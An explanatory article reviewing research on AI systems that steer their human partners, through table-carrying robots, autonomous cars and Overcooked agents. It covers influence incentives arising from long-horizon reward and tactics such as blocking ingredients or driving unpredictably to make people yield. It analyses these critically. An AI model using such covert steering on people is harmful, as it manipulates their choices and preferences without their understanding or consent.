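# How AI Agents Shape the Learning and Preferences of Their Human Partners

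## How an AI partner can change the person it works with

People adjust to the AI systems they work with. Drivers learn how much room a self-driving car leaves them, students come to rely on a tutoring program's hints, and viewers pick up interests from what a recommender system shows them. Much of this happens without anyone planning it, but engineers can also build systems that predict how people will adjust and choose actions accordingly. A system steers its human partner when it chooses actions because of how they will change that person's behaviour, knowledge or preferences. The human partner is the person who works with the system, learns from it or is served by it.

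There is less evidence on how such partnerships develop than their wide use would suggest. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on the subject. Twelve documented people adapting to the AI, and another seven found both sides adapting. Only eleven followed the partners beyond a single episode.

### Four targets of influence

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) introduces its work with a scene like this one. A person and a robot are cooking a meal, and the person starts on a salad because some tomatoes are within reach. The robot is clumsy at plating, so dinner would be ready sooner if it made the salad and the person plated the main course. The robot sets a plate down beside the person, who leaves the tomatoes and begins to plate. An agent trained for the paper influenced real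 players in much the same way in a cooking game.

The plate may have changed only the person's next action. If so, the effect lasts only as long as the plate is there, and the person goes back to the tomatoes the next day.

An AI partner may also change a person's latent strategy, the unobserved plan or habit that a system has to infer from behaviour. Hong and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly blocks a person's way to an ingredient. After a while the person stops going for it, even when the way is clear, so the agent no longer has to block them.

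A third possibility is a change in the person's internal model, meaning what they currently believe about the task, the world or the machine. After a few evenings, they may conclude that the robot cannot plate food, or that it will always bring them what they need. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) separates belief from strategy in a model of drivers who repeatedly meet the same autonomous car. A driver's strategy is how much weight they put on getting ahead versus avoiding a collision, and it can shift from moment to moment. Their belief about the car changes slowly over many meetings, on a scale from 0 (the car is assertive) to 1 (the car is defensive). Drivers who think the car will always give way push ahead of it, while those who expect it to push in hold back. Belief affects driving only through strategy, so it is hard to infer from a single manoeuvre.

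Slow changes of this kind can undo the steering that caused them. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times each. The car earned reward for slowing them down, and its software assumed that people would respond to a given move in the same way every time. It worked at first. By the last meetings the online participants were passing the car significantly more often, and the simulator drivers were covering more ground. The simulator drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so growing skill at the wheel is an unlikely explanation. They had learned what the car did and how to get round it. (Roundabouts were an exception online, where people had rarely yielded to begin with.)

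Finally, the plate may change what the person wants. They may discover they enjoy plating and ask to do it next time, or they may lose interest in cooking altogether. A preference shift is a change over time in what someone values or chooses. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, as when someone wants to eat healthily but also wants chips, so a system may satisfy one layer at the expense of another.

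All four changes can look the same to an observer, because in each case the person is holding a plate. Telling them apart requires a further test, such as removing the plate, correcting a mistaken belief about the robot, or asking which job the person would pick if both were equally convenient. Most systems do none of this, because their task performance does not depend on it.

### How a small loss now can pay for a larger gain later

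A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Reward is the number that training is meant to maximise; in the kitchen it might be the count of finished dishes. Reinforcement learning trains a policy over a sequence of actions. The system tries different actions, and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. The horizon is how many steps ahead the reward still counts. A myopic system has a horizon of one step, so it optimises only the immediate reward.

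Suppose the meal takes two rounds, with made-up numbers for the points. If the robot keeps to its own work and the person keeps chopping, the pair earns 5 points a round. If the robot instead carries a plate over, this takes the robot time, so the pair earns only 3 points in the first round. But the person then starts plating and keeps doing it, and the pair earns 9 points in the second round.

| Robot's choice in round one | Round one | Round two | Total |
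|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own work | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Carries a plate to the person | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A myopic robot keeps to its own work because that earns 5 points in the current round, while fetching the plate earns 3. A robot with a horizon of two rounds fetches the plate because that earns 12 points in total, while keeping to its own work earns 10. It gives up 2 points in the first round to gain 4 in the second, and that gain comes entirely from the change in the person. With a third round, the totals would be 21 and 15, since the robot loses the 2 points only once but gains 4 in every later round.

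Myopic systems, which optimise only for near-term reward, are safer in one respect, because they have no incentive to influence people in ways that take several steps or are rewarded late. But they can still influence people in ways that are rewarded immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline wins a click now and wears down the reader's trust later. A recommender with a horizon of one step will serve clickbait every time, because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. A longer horizon would include that loss and could make clickbait a bad choice.

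### Influence relative to a baseline

The table doesn't show that the robot caused the person to switch to plating. Perhaps they were about to finish the tomatoes and would have turned to the plates anyway. In that case, the robot could have kept to its own work and earned 5 + 9 = 14 points, and its trip with the plate was a waste. Any claim that a machine has influenced someone therefore needs a baseline for how the person would have changed without the machine.

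Carroll and colleagues put this formally. Let θ stand for everything in a person's mind that bears on how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let ξ be the path that θ takes over time. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀),

where π₀ is a policy of doing nothing. In words, the system has influence if the likely paths of the person's mind differ from the ones they would have followed had it stayed idle. Sagheb and colleagues use a narrower definition for robots. The person must depart from their baseline policy, and the robot's expected reward must also go up. If the plate annoys the cook so much that they come to dislike working with the robot, Carroll's definition counts that as influence and Sagheb's does not, unless the robot somehow profits. The narrower version suits engineers who want a robot that gets things done. For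 judging what a machine does to people it leaves out too much, since harm that earns the machine nothing is still harm.

The choice of baseline also matters. One could compare a tutoring program with no tutor, a textbook or a human teacher, and it might look helpful against one and harmful against another. The baseline is also not an ideal to protect, since people change their minds all the time because of good arguments or new evidence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the system with no incentive either way, because it leaves people free to change for their own reasons.

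### Incentives that nobody wrote down

The designer rewarded the kitchen robot for making dishes, not for changing the cook. But if the cook would otherwise have gone on chopping, the best available policy changes them. This is an influence incentive, which exists when every policy that is best for the system's objective changes the person relative to the baseline. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that such incentives are hard to avoid over long horizons. In this case, a person can move once, and irreversibly, from one way of judging outcomes to another, and the system's reward at each step is the person's own judgement at that moment. If the long-run average reward after the move can exceed the best average without it, then every optimal policy causes the move when the horizon is long enough.

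Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) showed this effect with physical robots in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. They trained one robot arm to block air hockey shots from another. The striker always aimed away from where its last shot was blocked. The blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left, but no reward for influencing the striker. One version of the blocker maximised its reward within each shot, and the striker spread its shots evenly between left, middle and right. The other version maximised reward across many shots and learned to block in places that drew the next shot to the left. The striker then fired left 41% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%, since it never aimed at the same place twice in a row. This blocker's average reward was 1.15, compared with 1.0 for the first version.

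Both players were machines, and the striker followed a fixed rule. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test the steering version against people but found it too brittle. Still, the experiment shows that steering can result from ordinary reward maximisation, given a long enough horizon and a partner whose next move depends on the last one.

Such an incentive can also exist in a system for a long time without having any effect. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when some behaviour would raise performance, hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were not there, revealed when training would lead the learner to act on it, and pursued when the learner does. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks does better if its users become more predictable. The incentive to make them so is present from the start, but a myopic training method may keep it hidden.

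Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test what leads a learner to give up present reward for later reward. The learner plays each round against its own past choice. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round and raises it in the next. A learner trained only on the present reward should never cooperate, and simple learners did not. But high rates of cooperation appeared under population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Although the reward was unchanged, learners that had cooperated in the past scored better, so the copying could favour them. An engineer who makes this kind of change to speed up training may not realise that it can affect users.

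### Adapting, steering and teaching

An adaptive system infers what its partner is doing and responds to it, while a steering system makes the same inference and then acts to change what the partner does. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an adaptive agent that sorts partners into types learned from recorded play and switches its behaviour as its estimate of the type changes. Another of Xie and colleagues' tests, a simulated chase, shows that adapting and steering differ little in engineering terms. The target moved one way or the other around a circle depending on where the pursuer had finished the previous round. With a horizon of one round, the pursuer learned to reach the target wherever it was. With a longer horizon, it learned to overshoot or stop short, which kept the target close to the pursuer's starting point.

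An AI partner can change people even when it only adapts to them. Sagheb and colleagues observe that a car that always yields may teach the drivers around it to be aggressive. Influencing differs from adapting in that the agent considers its effect on the person when choosing an action. Some systems do both. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that move a person into situations where the person's behaviour reveals their goal. A collaborative robot can then adapt to that goal, while a competing robot can use it against the person.

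Teaching is steering that aims to change a person's internal model. Good teaching gives the pupil truer beliefs or better skills without having to change what the pupil wants. Steering can also make a person's internal model worse. Mun and colleagues criticise earlier controllers on these grounds, which kept drivers yielding by making the car hard to predict. Their own controller trades off influence against transparency, and in a user study it earned more trust while performing about as well.

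It is much harder to separate teaching someone from changing what they want. Kanwal and Tran collect a good deal of psychological evidence suggesting that people don't have a finished list of preferences. After choosing between two things, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. The way a question is worded can also affect preferences. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. For example, a cook who has never plated a dish might try it because a plate happens to be there, and love it. The robot may have helped the cook discover an existing taste, or it may have helped create a new one. There may be no fact that settles which, and asking the cook afterwards won't help much because the cook will have changed by then.

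### When steering is acceptable

People ordinarily distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation by how they work. Persuasion offers a person reasons or incentives that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works, but philosophers disagree about whether the wrong lies in hiding the influence, intending it, bypassing the person's reasoning or harming them.

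The plate fits none of these neatly. The cook can see it and ignore it, but the robot didn't explain why it put the plate there, and the cook may never suspect it had a reason. If the robot had said that it plates badly and asked to swap, the dinner would probably have been the same. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries a risk, because the skill that lets a more knowledgeable agent coach its partner also lets an agent with the wrong objective make people worse off. The reward in the kitchen counts dishes, so it would be just as high if the cook hated plating. A higher score therefore can't show whether steering is acceptable help. That depends on what the person understood about the steering, whether they would have agreed to it, and whether their preferences from before or after the change should decide.

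## A robot that leads its partner to a better way of sharing a task

A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. The robot's camera points forward, so the pair is less likely to hit something if the robot faces the door. Someone who doesn't know about the camera may well start turning the table the other way. The roboticist Stefanos Nikolaidis and several colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, used this task in a series of papers from 2016 onwards. They wanted a robot that would weigh its partner's preference against the pair's performance.

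Much earlier work had treated the robot as an assistant. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) use reward to distinguish an assistant from an "equal partner". An assistant robot shares the human partner's reward and mainly has to find out what that reward is. A robot acting as an equal partner has its own reward, because it may have information that the person lacks. It can't control the person directly, so it has to steer them.

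A robot that always follows the person will carry the table badly when the person makes a bad choice. Refusing to follow would get the table into the right position, but the researchers expected people to lose trust in a robot that always did this. So they designed a robot that leads people who are willing to switch and follows the rest. It has to learn whether its partner is willing to switch while they are already holding the table.

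### The bounded-memory adaptation model

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed a simple model of what people do when a robot's way of doing a task differs from theirs. In the model, a mode is one complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise until the robot faces the door. At any moment the person and the robot each follow one mode, and the two modes may differ.

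The person in the model remembers only the last k steps and takes the mode the robot followed most often in those steps to be the robot's way of working. If it differs from their own, they switch to it at the next step with probability α; otherwise they keep their own. The researchers call α the person's adaptability, which ranges from 0 (never switches) to 1 (switches at once). The model also includes a small chance of a random move to account for slips.

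The memory length, k, affected how well the robot interpreted people's behaviour. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1, so the robot assumed a memory of one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched plans at the same moment and then both switched back. The robot interpreted the person's return to their original plan as a sign that they were following the robot, so it kept pushing people who had shown that they didn't want to change. Some of them were very unhappy with it. With k set to 3, the robot interpreted the same behaviour correctly.

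The model describes a change in the person's latent strategy but leaves out their internal model. A person may switch strategies because they have worked out where the camera points or because they are tired of resisting the robot, and α is the same in both cases.

### Estimating adaptability while acting

In these experiments the robot considered five possible values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It began by treating them as equally likely, so its average estimate was 0.5. The first clash didn't change the estimate, because the person hadn't yet seen which way the robot would turn. After the person's next move, the robot multiplied the probability of each value by the chance that a person with that adaptability would have made that move. It then rescaled the results so that they added up to 1.

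The chance that the person keeps to their own direction is 1 − α. If we ignore random moves, one such refusal changes the five probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average estimate of α falls to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person had switched at the first opportunity, the order of the probabilities would have been reversed and the average would have risen to 0.75.

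A planning program computes the best action in advance for each table position and each estimate of α. Turning towards the better goal is useful early on even if the person resists, because their response shows whether it is worth continuing.

### When giving in is the better choice

Suppose first that the robot knows α, the chance that the person switches each time the robot insists. If α is 0.8, the robot can expect to insist 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. If α is 0.2, it can expect to insist five times. For a robot arm, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) used a penalty of 0.32 points for each disagreement, with 11 points for the better goal and 10 for the worse one.

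| Chance of switching (α) | Expected number of disagreements | Expected cost | Gain from insisting, after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | +0.36 |
| 0.32 | 3.125 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.60 | −0.60 |

The robot does better by insisting when α is greater than the value lost in one disagreement divided by the extra value of the better goal, which here is 0.32/1. Below that threshold, it does better by yielding at once. If α were known and fixed, the robot would learn nothing new from a refusal, so it would either yield immediately or insist until the person switched.

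A robot that insists for a while gives in because its estimate has changed. With the starting estimate of 0.5, one round of insisting has an expected gain of 0.5 points against a loss of 0.32, so the robot tries it. After one refusal, the expected gain falls to 0.25, and the robot yields. If the better goal were worth 5 points more instead of 1, the robot would yield only after the fifth refusal by the same calculation. The number of times a person has to refuse therefore depends on how much better the designer thinks the robot's way is.

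Disagreement lowers the robot's reward for a different reason in each task. When two partners turn a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, and the delay lowers the reward because the planner values a late reward less than an early one. A robot whose partner never gives in has to yield to finish at all. In the arm task, the person only moves a joystick and the robot does all the physical work, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added the penalty of 0.32 by hand, intending to protect the person's trust, although the reward doesn't include trust itself.

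The penalty doesn't guarantee that a stubborn person gets their way. In simulations with users whose α was 0, the arm still sometimes went to the goal it was built to favour. These users began by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot identified them as stubborn, it was already close to that goal.

### The table and the robot arm

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the fullest account of the table experiment. The 69 participants took part online, clicking buttons and watching videos of the robot. The researchers encouraged them to prefer the worse arrangement by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way, and excluded anyone who still chose the better one. One group worked with the robot that leads and then yields, a second with a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with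 them, and a third with a robot that never yielded.

In the arm experiment, 51 people from the local community used a joystick to steer a real robot arm and clear two bottles from a table. Each person did this three times. In one comparison group, the arm always helped the person reach the bottle they were aiming for, and in the other it always went to its own bottle.

| | Follows the person | Leads, then yields | Never yields |
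|---|---|---|---|
| Table: people who ended with the robot's arrangement | 26% | 57% | 100%, as there was no other way to finish |
| Table: trust compared with the robot that leads | About the same | – | Lower (p = 0.048) |
| Arm: people who changed to the robot's bottle at least once | 2 of 17 | 12 of 16 | Arm always took its own bottle |
| Arm: trust compared with the robot that leads | No significant difference | 3.94 out of 5 | Lower (p = 0.010) |

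By the last trial with the arm, 9 of the 16 people in the leading-robot group were guiding it to the bottle they hadn't originally chosen. This group's average task score was significantly higher than that of people whose arm simply followed them, and significantly lower than that of people whose arm never yielded. The researchers had hoped for this trade-off, which kept most of the trust and gained part of the performance.

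The evidence that the robot caused people to change is good, since so few changed when the arm followed them, but the evidence on trust is weaker. In the table study, the robot that leads scored higher than the unyielding one on trustworthiness, but not on satisfaction or on how well people felt they had worked together. In the arm study, the researchers told people in the two groups with an adapting robot that it "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the group whose robot never yielded. Some of the difference in trust may be because that group had less reason to expect the arm not to follow their inputs.

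### Telling the partner what to do

In these studies, the robot influenced its partner only through its movements. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let the robot speak in an online version of the table task with 151 participants. One robot could give a command, "Let's rotate the table clockwise," another could say, "I think I know the best way of doing the task," and a third remained silent.

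With the silent robot, 60% of people adapted, compared with 79% with the robot that claimed to know best, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the robot that gave commands, everyone adapted, and people found it about as trustworthy as the silent one. The researchers could not establish that the robot that claimed to know best was also about as trustworthy as the silent one. They suspected that its words "I think" had made it sound unsure, so in a follow-up it said "I know the best way of doing the task." The share who adapted rose to 90%, again not a significant change, and trust did not improve. One participant wrote that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it."

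The robot lost no influence in this task by saying what it was trying to do. Whether it would lose any by explaining why remains untested, because "I know the best way" is hardly a reason. It doesn't mention the camera, and the person can't check it. Nikolaidis and colleagues make this point and suggest trying a robot that explains that it can't see the door. They contrast their result with earlier research on cars, where drivers, who could see the obstacle for themselves, preferred to hear why the car was braking and drove better for it.

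Another problem with treating the robot's statement as openness is that the planning model does not account for whether the statement is true. The model represents the statement as an action that may raise the person's adaptability, α, and the robot uses it when its estimate of α is low. A robot that was wrong about the best arrangement would make the same statement at the same moment, and the model would predict the same effect.

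### Repeated encounters

The bounded-memory model treats α as fixed for the length of a task, but the researchers' follow-up experiments suggested that people change more than this allows. In one experiment, 43 people did the table task in two parts. Those who refused to adapt in the first part trusted the robot more afterwards, and the researchers had expected this to make them more willing to follow it. But they had also become more confident in their own ability after seeing their way work, and only 13% of them switched in the second part.

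In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had stood firm in the table task, 79% stood firm again in the hallway, while only half of those who had given way did so again. Some of the people who stood firm explained that they knew from the table task that the robot would eventually move, so they had been estimating its adaptability much as it had been estimating theirs.

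Later work studied this problem mostly with cars, which lose influence over human drivers as the drivers learn what to expect. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found that robots kept their influence longer when they made their actions harder to anticipate. Sagheb and colleagues' 2025 framework had the robot keep learning how a person's responses were changing. They tested it with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, the framework maintained the robot's influence better than earlier methods did.

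A robot that influences its partner can lose that partner's trust, as in the 2026 driving study by Mun and colleagues, in which 30 people each met three versions of a merging car 20 times. Drivers gave the car that yielded predictably a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but they increasingly took advantage of it. They gave a median of 2 to a car that used unpredictability to make people yield. A third version switched to unpredictable driving when too many of its merges failed or when drivers seemed to expect it to yield. It held drivers back about as well as the second car and had a higher median trust rating of 3, but this was still below the middle of the scale, and drivers were significantly less comfortable with it than with the predictable car.

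This differs from the table study, where the most explicit robot was also the most effective, probably because the partners' interests were different. Someone carrying a table has little to lose by turning it the other way, so they can go along with the robot once they know what it is doing. A driver who lets the car in loses ground, so knowing what the car will do helps them resist. Being open probably makes a robot much less effective when its partner doesn't share its goal, but does little harm when they do.

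Other recent studies suggest that a single number for adaptability is too simple. *Nikolaidis's* fixed α cannot represent a person who wants to lead in one setting and follow in another. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes such a person in a study of blind people using a navigation robot. The participant at first refused to let the robot deal with passers-by, because independence was part of who they were. Later they let it do so in noisy places, because they had found that it was better at getting people to move.

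A robot can also be a better partner without leading. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people painted alongside four versions of a robot for seven rounds each. They ranked the versions that adapted their movements to the person's use of space significantly higher, and reported that these versions got in the way less. But when the partners don't fully know the task, steering can help in ways that following cannot. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), agents trained to steer their teammates scored higher than other trained agents when working with one or two human partners on some tasks that need close coordination. The study's main measure was the team's score.

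### What a trust rating can show

Nikolaidis and colleagues present retained trust as one of the main achievements of their method. But this trust doesn't show that the steering was acceptable, because people may trust a robot whether or not it leads them to a better option. In the arm experiment, neither bottle was actually better. The researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then gave the other one the higher reward, to represent a case in which, say, one bottle was too heavy. The people who switched gained nothing by it, yet trust was still high.

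It is also largely unclear whether people understood what was happening. Several participants who adapted in the table study made up explanations for the robot's behaviour, such as that it couldn't move backwards, when the real reason was its camera. The researchers don't report telling participants that the robot was estimating how readily they would give way.

The robot's method also creates a selection effect. It keeps pressing people who are likely to switch and stops when someone resists, so it puts the least pressure on the people most likely to resent being led. We would therefore expect average trust in such a robot to be high whether its goal is good or bad. Trust can also have other sources. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, review evidence that people in healthcare settings trust a physical robot more than a tablet and are more likely to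 follow its instructions. They warn that a robot's physical presence may also make people easier to influence.

A low trust rating is more informative than a high one. People who worked with an unyielding robot noticed that it ignored them, and some called it stubborn or badly programmed. A designer who requires a robot to keep its partner's trust while steering them will at least avoid building an unyielding one.

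A better argument for the robot that yields is that its partner could refuse. The partner could see the disagreement, because the table stopped moving and a message appeared on the screen, and people who held out usually got their way. This may not be enough to make the influence legitimate, and people were not equally well placed to refuse. In the two-part table experiment, people who trusted the robot more at the start and people who were less confident in their own ability were the most likely to switch.

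## A cooking-game partner that changes what its teammate does

The table-carrying robot relied on its designers' hand-written model of people, in which one number represented how readily a partner would switch. Hong and colleagues instead gave a learning program recordings of people playing a video game together, from which it learned how to get a new teammate to do something different. The program didn't play with anyone until the researchers tested it.

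The game is a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three ingredients (onions or tomatoes) in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. At each step, a player can stand still, move one square or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both players earn the same points, so they gain by dividing the work well, but people often divide it badly. They tend to take the next available job and rarely try to change what the other player is doing.

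### Learning from recordings

A system that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and the early ones go badly. With a human partner, this wastes people's time, and in a real kitchen it could hurt them. A simulated person could stand in during training, but it would have to reproduce the habits and mistakes that make real people open to influence, and nobody knows how to write all of those down. Offline reinforcement learning avoids both problems by training a policy on a fixed set of recordings, so the system doesn't try anything out during training.

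Each recording is a long list of steps. A step consists of the situation, the action the player took, the reward and the situation that followed. From these the program estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The estimate has to satisfy

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Hong and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. This agent is far from myopic.

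Recordings show only some of the possible actions in any situation. The neural network has to estimate the value of the others without examples, and some of its estimates are too high. The policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick overestimated ones. A system learning by trial and error would take such an action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline system never gets that correction.

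Hong and colleagues used a method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ]

The sum runs over all available actions, a_rec is the action in the recording, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is always close to the highest value of any action. If the network gives the recorded action a value of 5 and the only other action a value of 8, the penalty is 3.05 times α. If the other action's value drops to 2, the penalty shrinks to 0.05 times α. Training therefore lowers the values of actions that nobody took, and the agent ends up preferring actions that the recordings support.

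### A tactic no player had shown

Even a method this cautious can find a new tactic, because the penalty applies to single actions in single situations, and a new tactic can consist entirely of familiar actions in an unfamiliar order. Researchers call combining actions in this way "stitching".

In one recording, a player carrying a plate decides to fetch onions instead and drops the plate on a counter. In another, a player on their way to do something else comes across a plate, picks it up and serves the soup. The second recording ends in a reward, so training gives a high value to situations in which a plate lies near the teammate. Putting a plate down, as in the first recording, can create such a situation, so training passes the value back to that act, even though the player who did it gained nothing. The agent can then leave a plate near its teammate on purpose.

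This only works if the program treats the two situations as similar. To help it do so, Hong and colleagues described the kitchen with 64 hand-chosen features, such as the agent's position relative to the other player and to the nearest plate, onion and pot. They also rescored the recordings as if some soups were worth double, although people had played under the ordinary rules, where every soup was worth the same.

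In a task called Human Deliver, a soup counted double if the agent's human teammate delivered it. Suppose the agent can deliver a soup itself for 1 point, or leave a plate and earn 2 points if the teammate takes it and nothing otherwise. Leaving the plate earns more on average if the teammate takes it more than half the time. The recordings show how often people pick up plates that happen to be close by, so the agent can use them to estimate that chance.

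The training data for this experiment came from 25 games of 1,200 steps each. In 20, both people played normally. In the other five, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no player passing a plate to another the way their agent did. Still, those five games must have put more objects on counters than ordinary play would, and the researchers didn't test whether the agent would have learned its tactic without them.

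The tests used two kitchens in which it often helps for players to pass things to each other. The task was Human Deliver in one kitchen and Tomato Bonus, in which soups made only of tomatoes counted double, in the other. Hong and colleagues compared their agent with one that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated the ten highest-scoring games, and one that had learned by playing with other programs in a simulator. Ten people took part, and each agent played 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen.

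According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, teams with the offline agent averaged 220 points in Human Deliver, about 50% more than teams with the best of the other agents, and 165 in Tomato Bonus, about double. The imitators were at a disadvantage because they copied people who were playing for a different reward. The agent trained in a simulator was also at a disadvantage, because its training partners played differently from the people it later played with.

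### Blocking the onions until the teammate turns away

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues tried to change the teammate's latent strategy, so that a person would go for tomatoes without further prompting. They chose two more open kitchens where the players could get in each other's way, and again made tomato soups worth double. An agent can't do anything else while it stands in front of the onions, so it needs a way to determine when it can stop.

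The agent therefore had a second network, an encoder, which summarised the last four situations in eight numbers representing the teammate's strategy. The recordings had no strategy labels, so the researchers trained the encoder together with another network that predicted the person's next action from the eight numbers alone. The summary therefore had to contain whatever helps to predict the person. A further term in the training penalised abrupt changes in the summary from one step to the next. The agent chose its actions from the state of the kitchen and this summary, using conservative Q-learning as before.

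With this summary, the agent can block the onions only while its teammate seems to be heading for them, then go back to its own work. If the teammate turned back to the onions, the summary would change and the agent could block them again.

Four steps of memory are enough to show which way somebody is walking, but probably too few to distinguish a settled plan from a passing intention. The encoder's "strategy" may therefore be closer to "heading for the onions" than to "prefers onions".

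The researchers collected 20 new recordings for each kitchen. In each pair, they told one player about the tomato bonus and the other only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to steer the other, so the data already contained such attempts. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when to use a steering tactic, but not that it can invent one. Hong and colleagues leave open whether one system could do both.

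With human teammates, the agent with the encoder scored higher than all the others. According to Science News, inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly 50% on average. Another agent received the same recent history but wasn't separately trained to predict the person. It did much better than agents without any history, but worse than the one with the encoder. Hong and colleagues suspect that it is easier for an agent to learn about the person and how to influence them separately than together.

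### How the earlier method handled a changing partner

The idea of summarising a partner's strategy in a few numbers came from LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), the method behind Xie and colleagues' air hockey robots. LILI assumes that the partner changes strategy only between rounds. After each round, its encoder uses the events of that round to predict the partner's strategy in the next. A robot trained to maximise reward across many rounds can use these predictions to steer its partner.

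Assuming one strategy per round suits air hockey, where each shot is a separate round. LILI blocked 91% of the robot striker's last 100 shots. A standard learning method with no model of the opponent specialised in one half of the table and blocked 44%. In the cooking game, though, people change their minds partway through. An agent that expected one strategy per game could not detect that its teammate had given up on onions, and might keep blocking until the end.

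LILI also needs to practise with its partner while it learns. Against the robot striker, it learned to block the puck with the edges of the paddle, which worked for the robot's precise shots but not for a person's imprecise ones. So when the striker was a person, Xie and colleagues tested only a version that predicted the striker's next aim without trying to influence it. This version blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert player, while the standard method blocked 18.

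Hong and colleagues compared their agent with a modified LILI that learned from recordings and updated its estimate every few steps. The modified LILI scored well below their agent, but this is weak evidence against the original, which its designers built for separate rounds and live practice. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) extended LILI towards human partners in *RILI*. They trained a robot with a range of partners who reacted in different and changing ways, then had it build towers with people. The robot adapts to a new person by drawing on behaviour that worked with earlier partners.

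### Whether the score shows that people changed

Hong and colleagues wanted to show that their agents did well because people changed what they did, not just because the agents were good at cooking. As part of their evidence, they report that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. They take this as a sign that coordination improved during the game.

But scores would rise during a game even if neither player changed how they played, because every game starts with an empty pot and no one earns points until the first soup is cooked and delivered. Suppose a pair plays the same way throughout, delivering its first soup at step 60 and another every 25 steps after that. It will deliver two soups in the first 100 steps and four in the last 100.

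People also get better with practice. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which demonstrates software for running such experiments, 18 pairs of people played 20 rounds of Overcooked. Their scores rose steadily, even without an AI partner trained to influence them. When 23 other people played with an AI partner that never changed, scores stayed flat, probably because the AI could do most of the work alone, which hid whatever the people were learning. Hong and colleagues' agent depended more on its teammate, so any improvement in the teammate's play would affect the score more clearly.

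If the games were spread evenly, each of the ten people played three with every agent in every kitchen, or more than fifty in all. Hong and colleagues don't mention any practice games or say in what order people played with the agents. They report the gain from the first 100 steps to the last 100 only for their own agents. If people who played with the imitators improved just as much, the gain would not be evidence of steering.

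Comparing average scores between agents is more informative, because all of them start with an empty pot. A better agent might still score higher just by cooking faster. In the onion experiment, the researchers tested this by pairing every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and ignored what the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the encoder agent's advantage seems to depend on having a partner who can respond.

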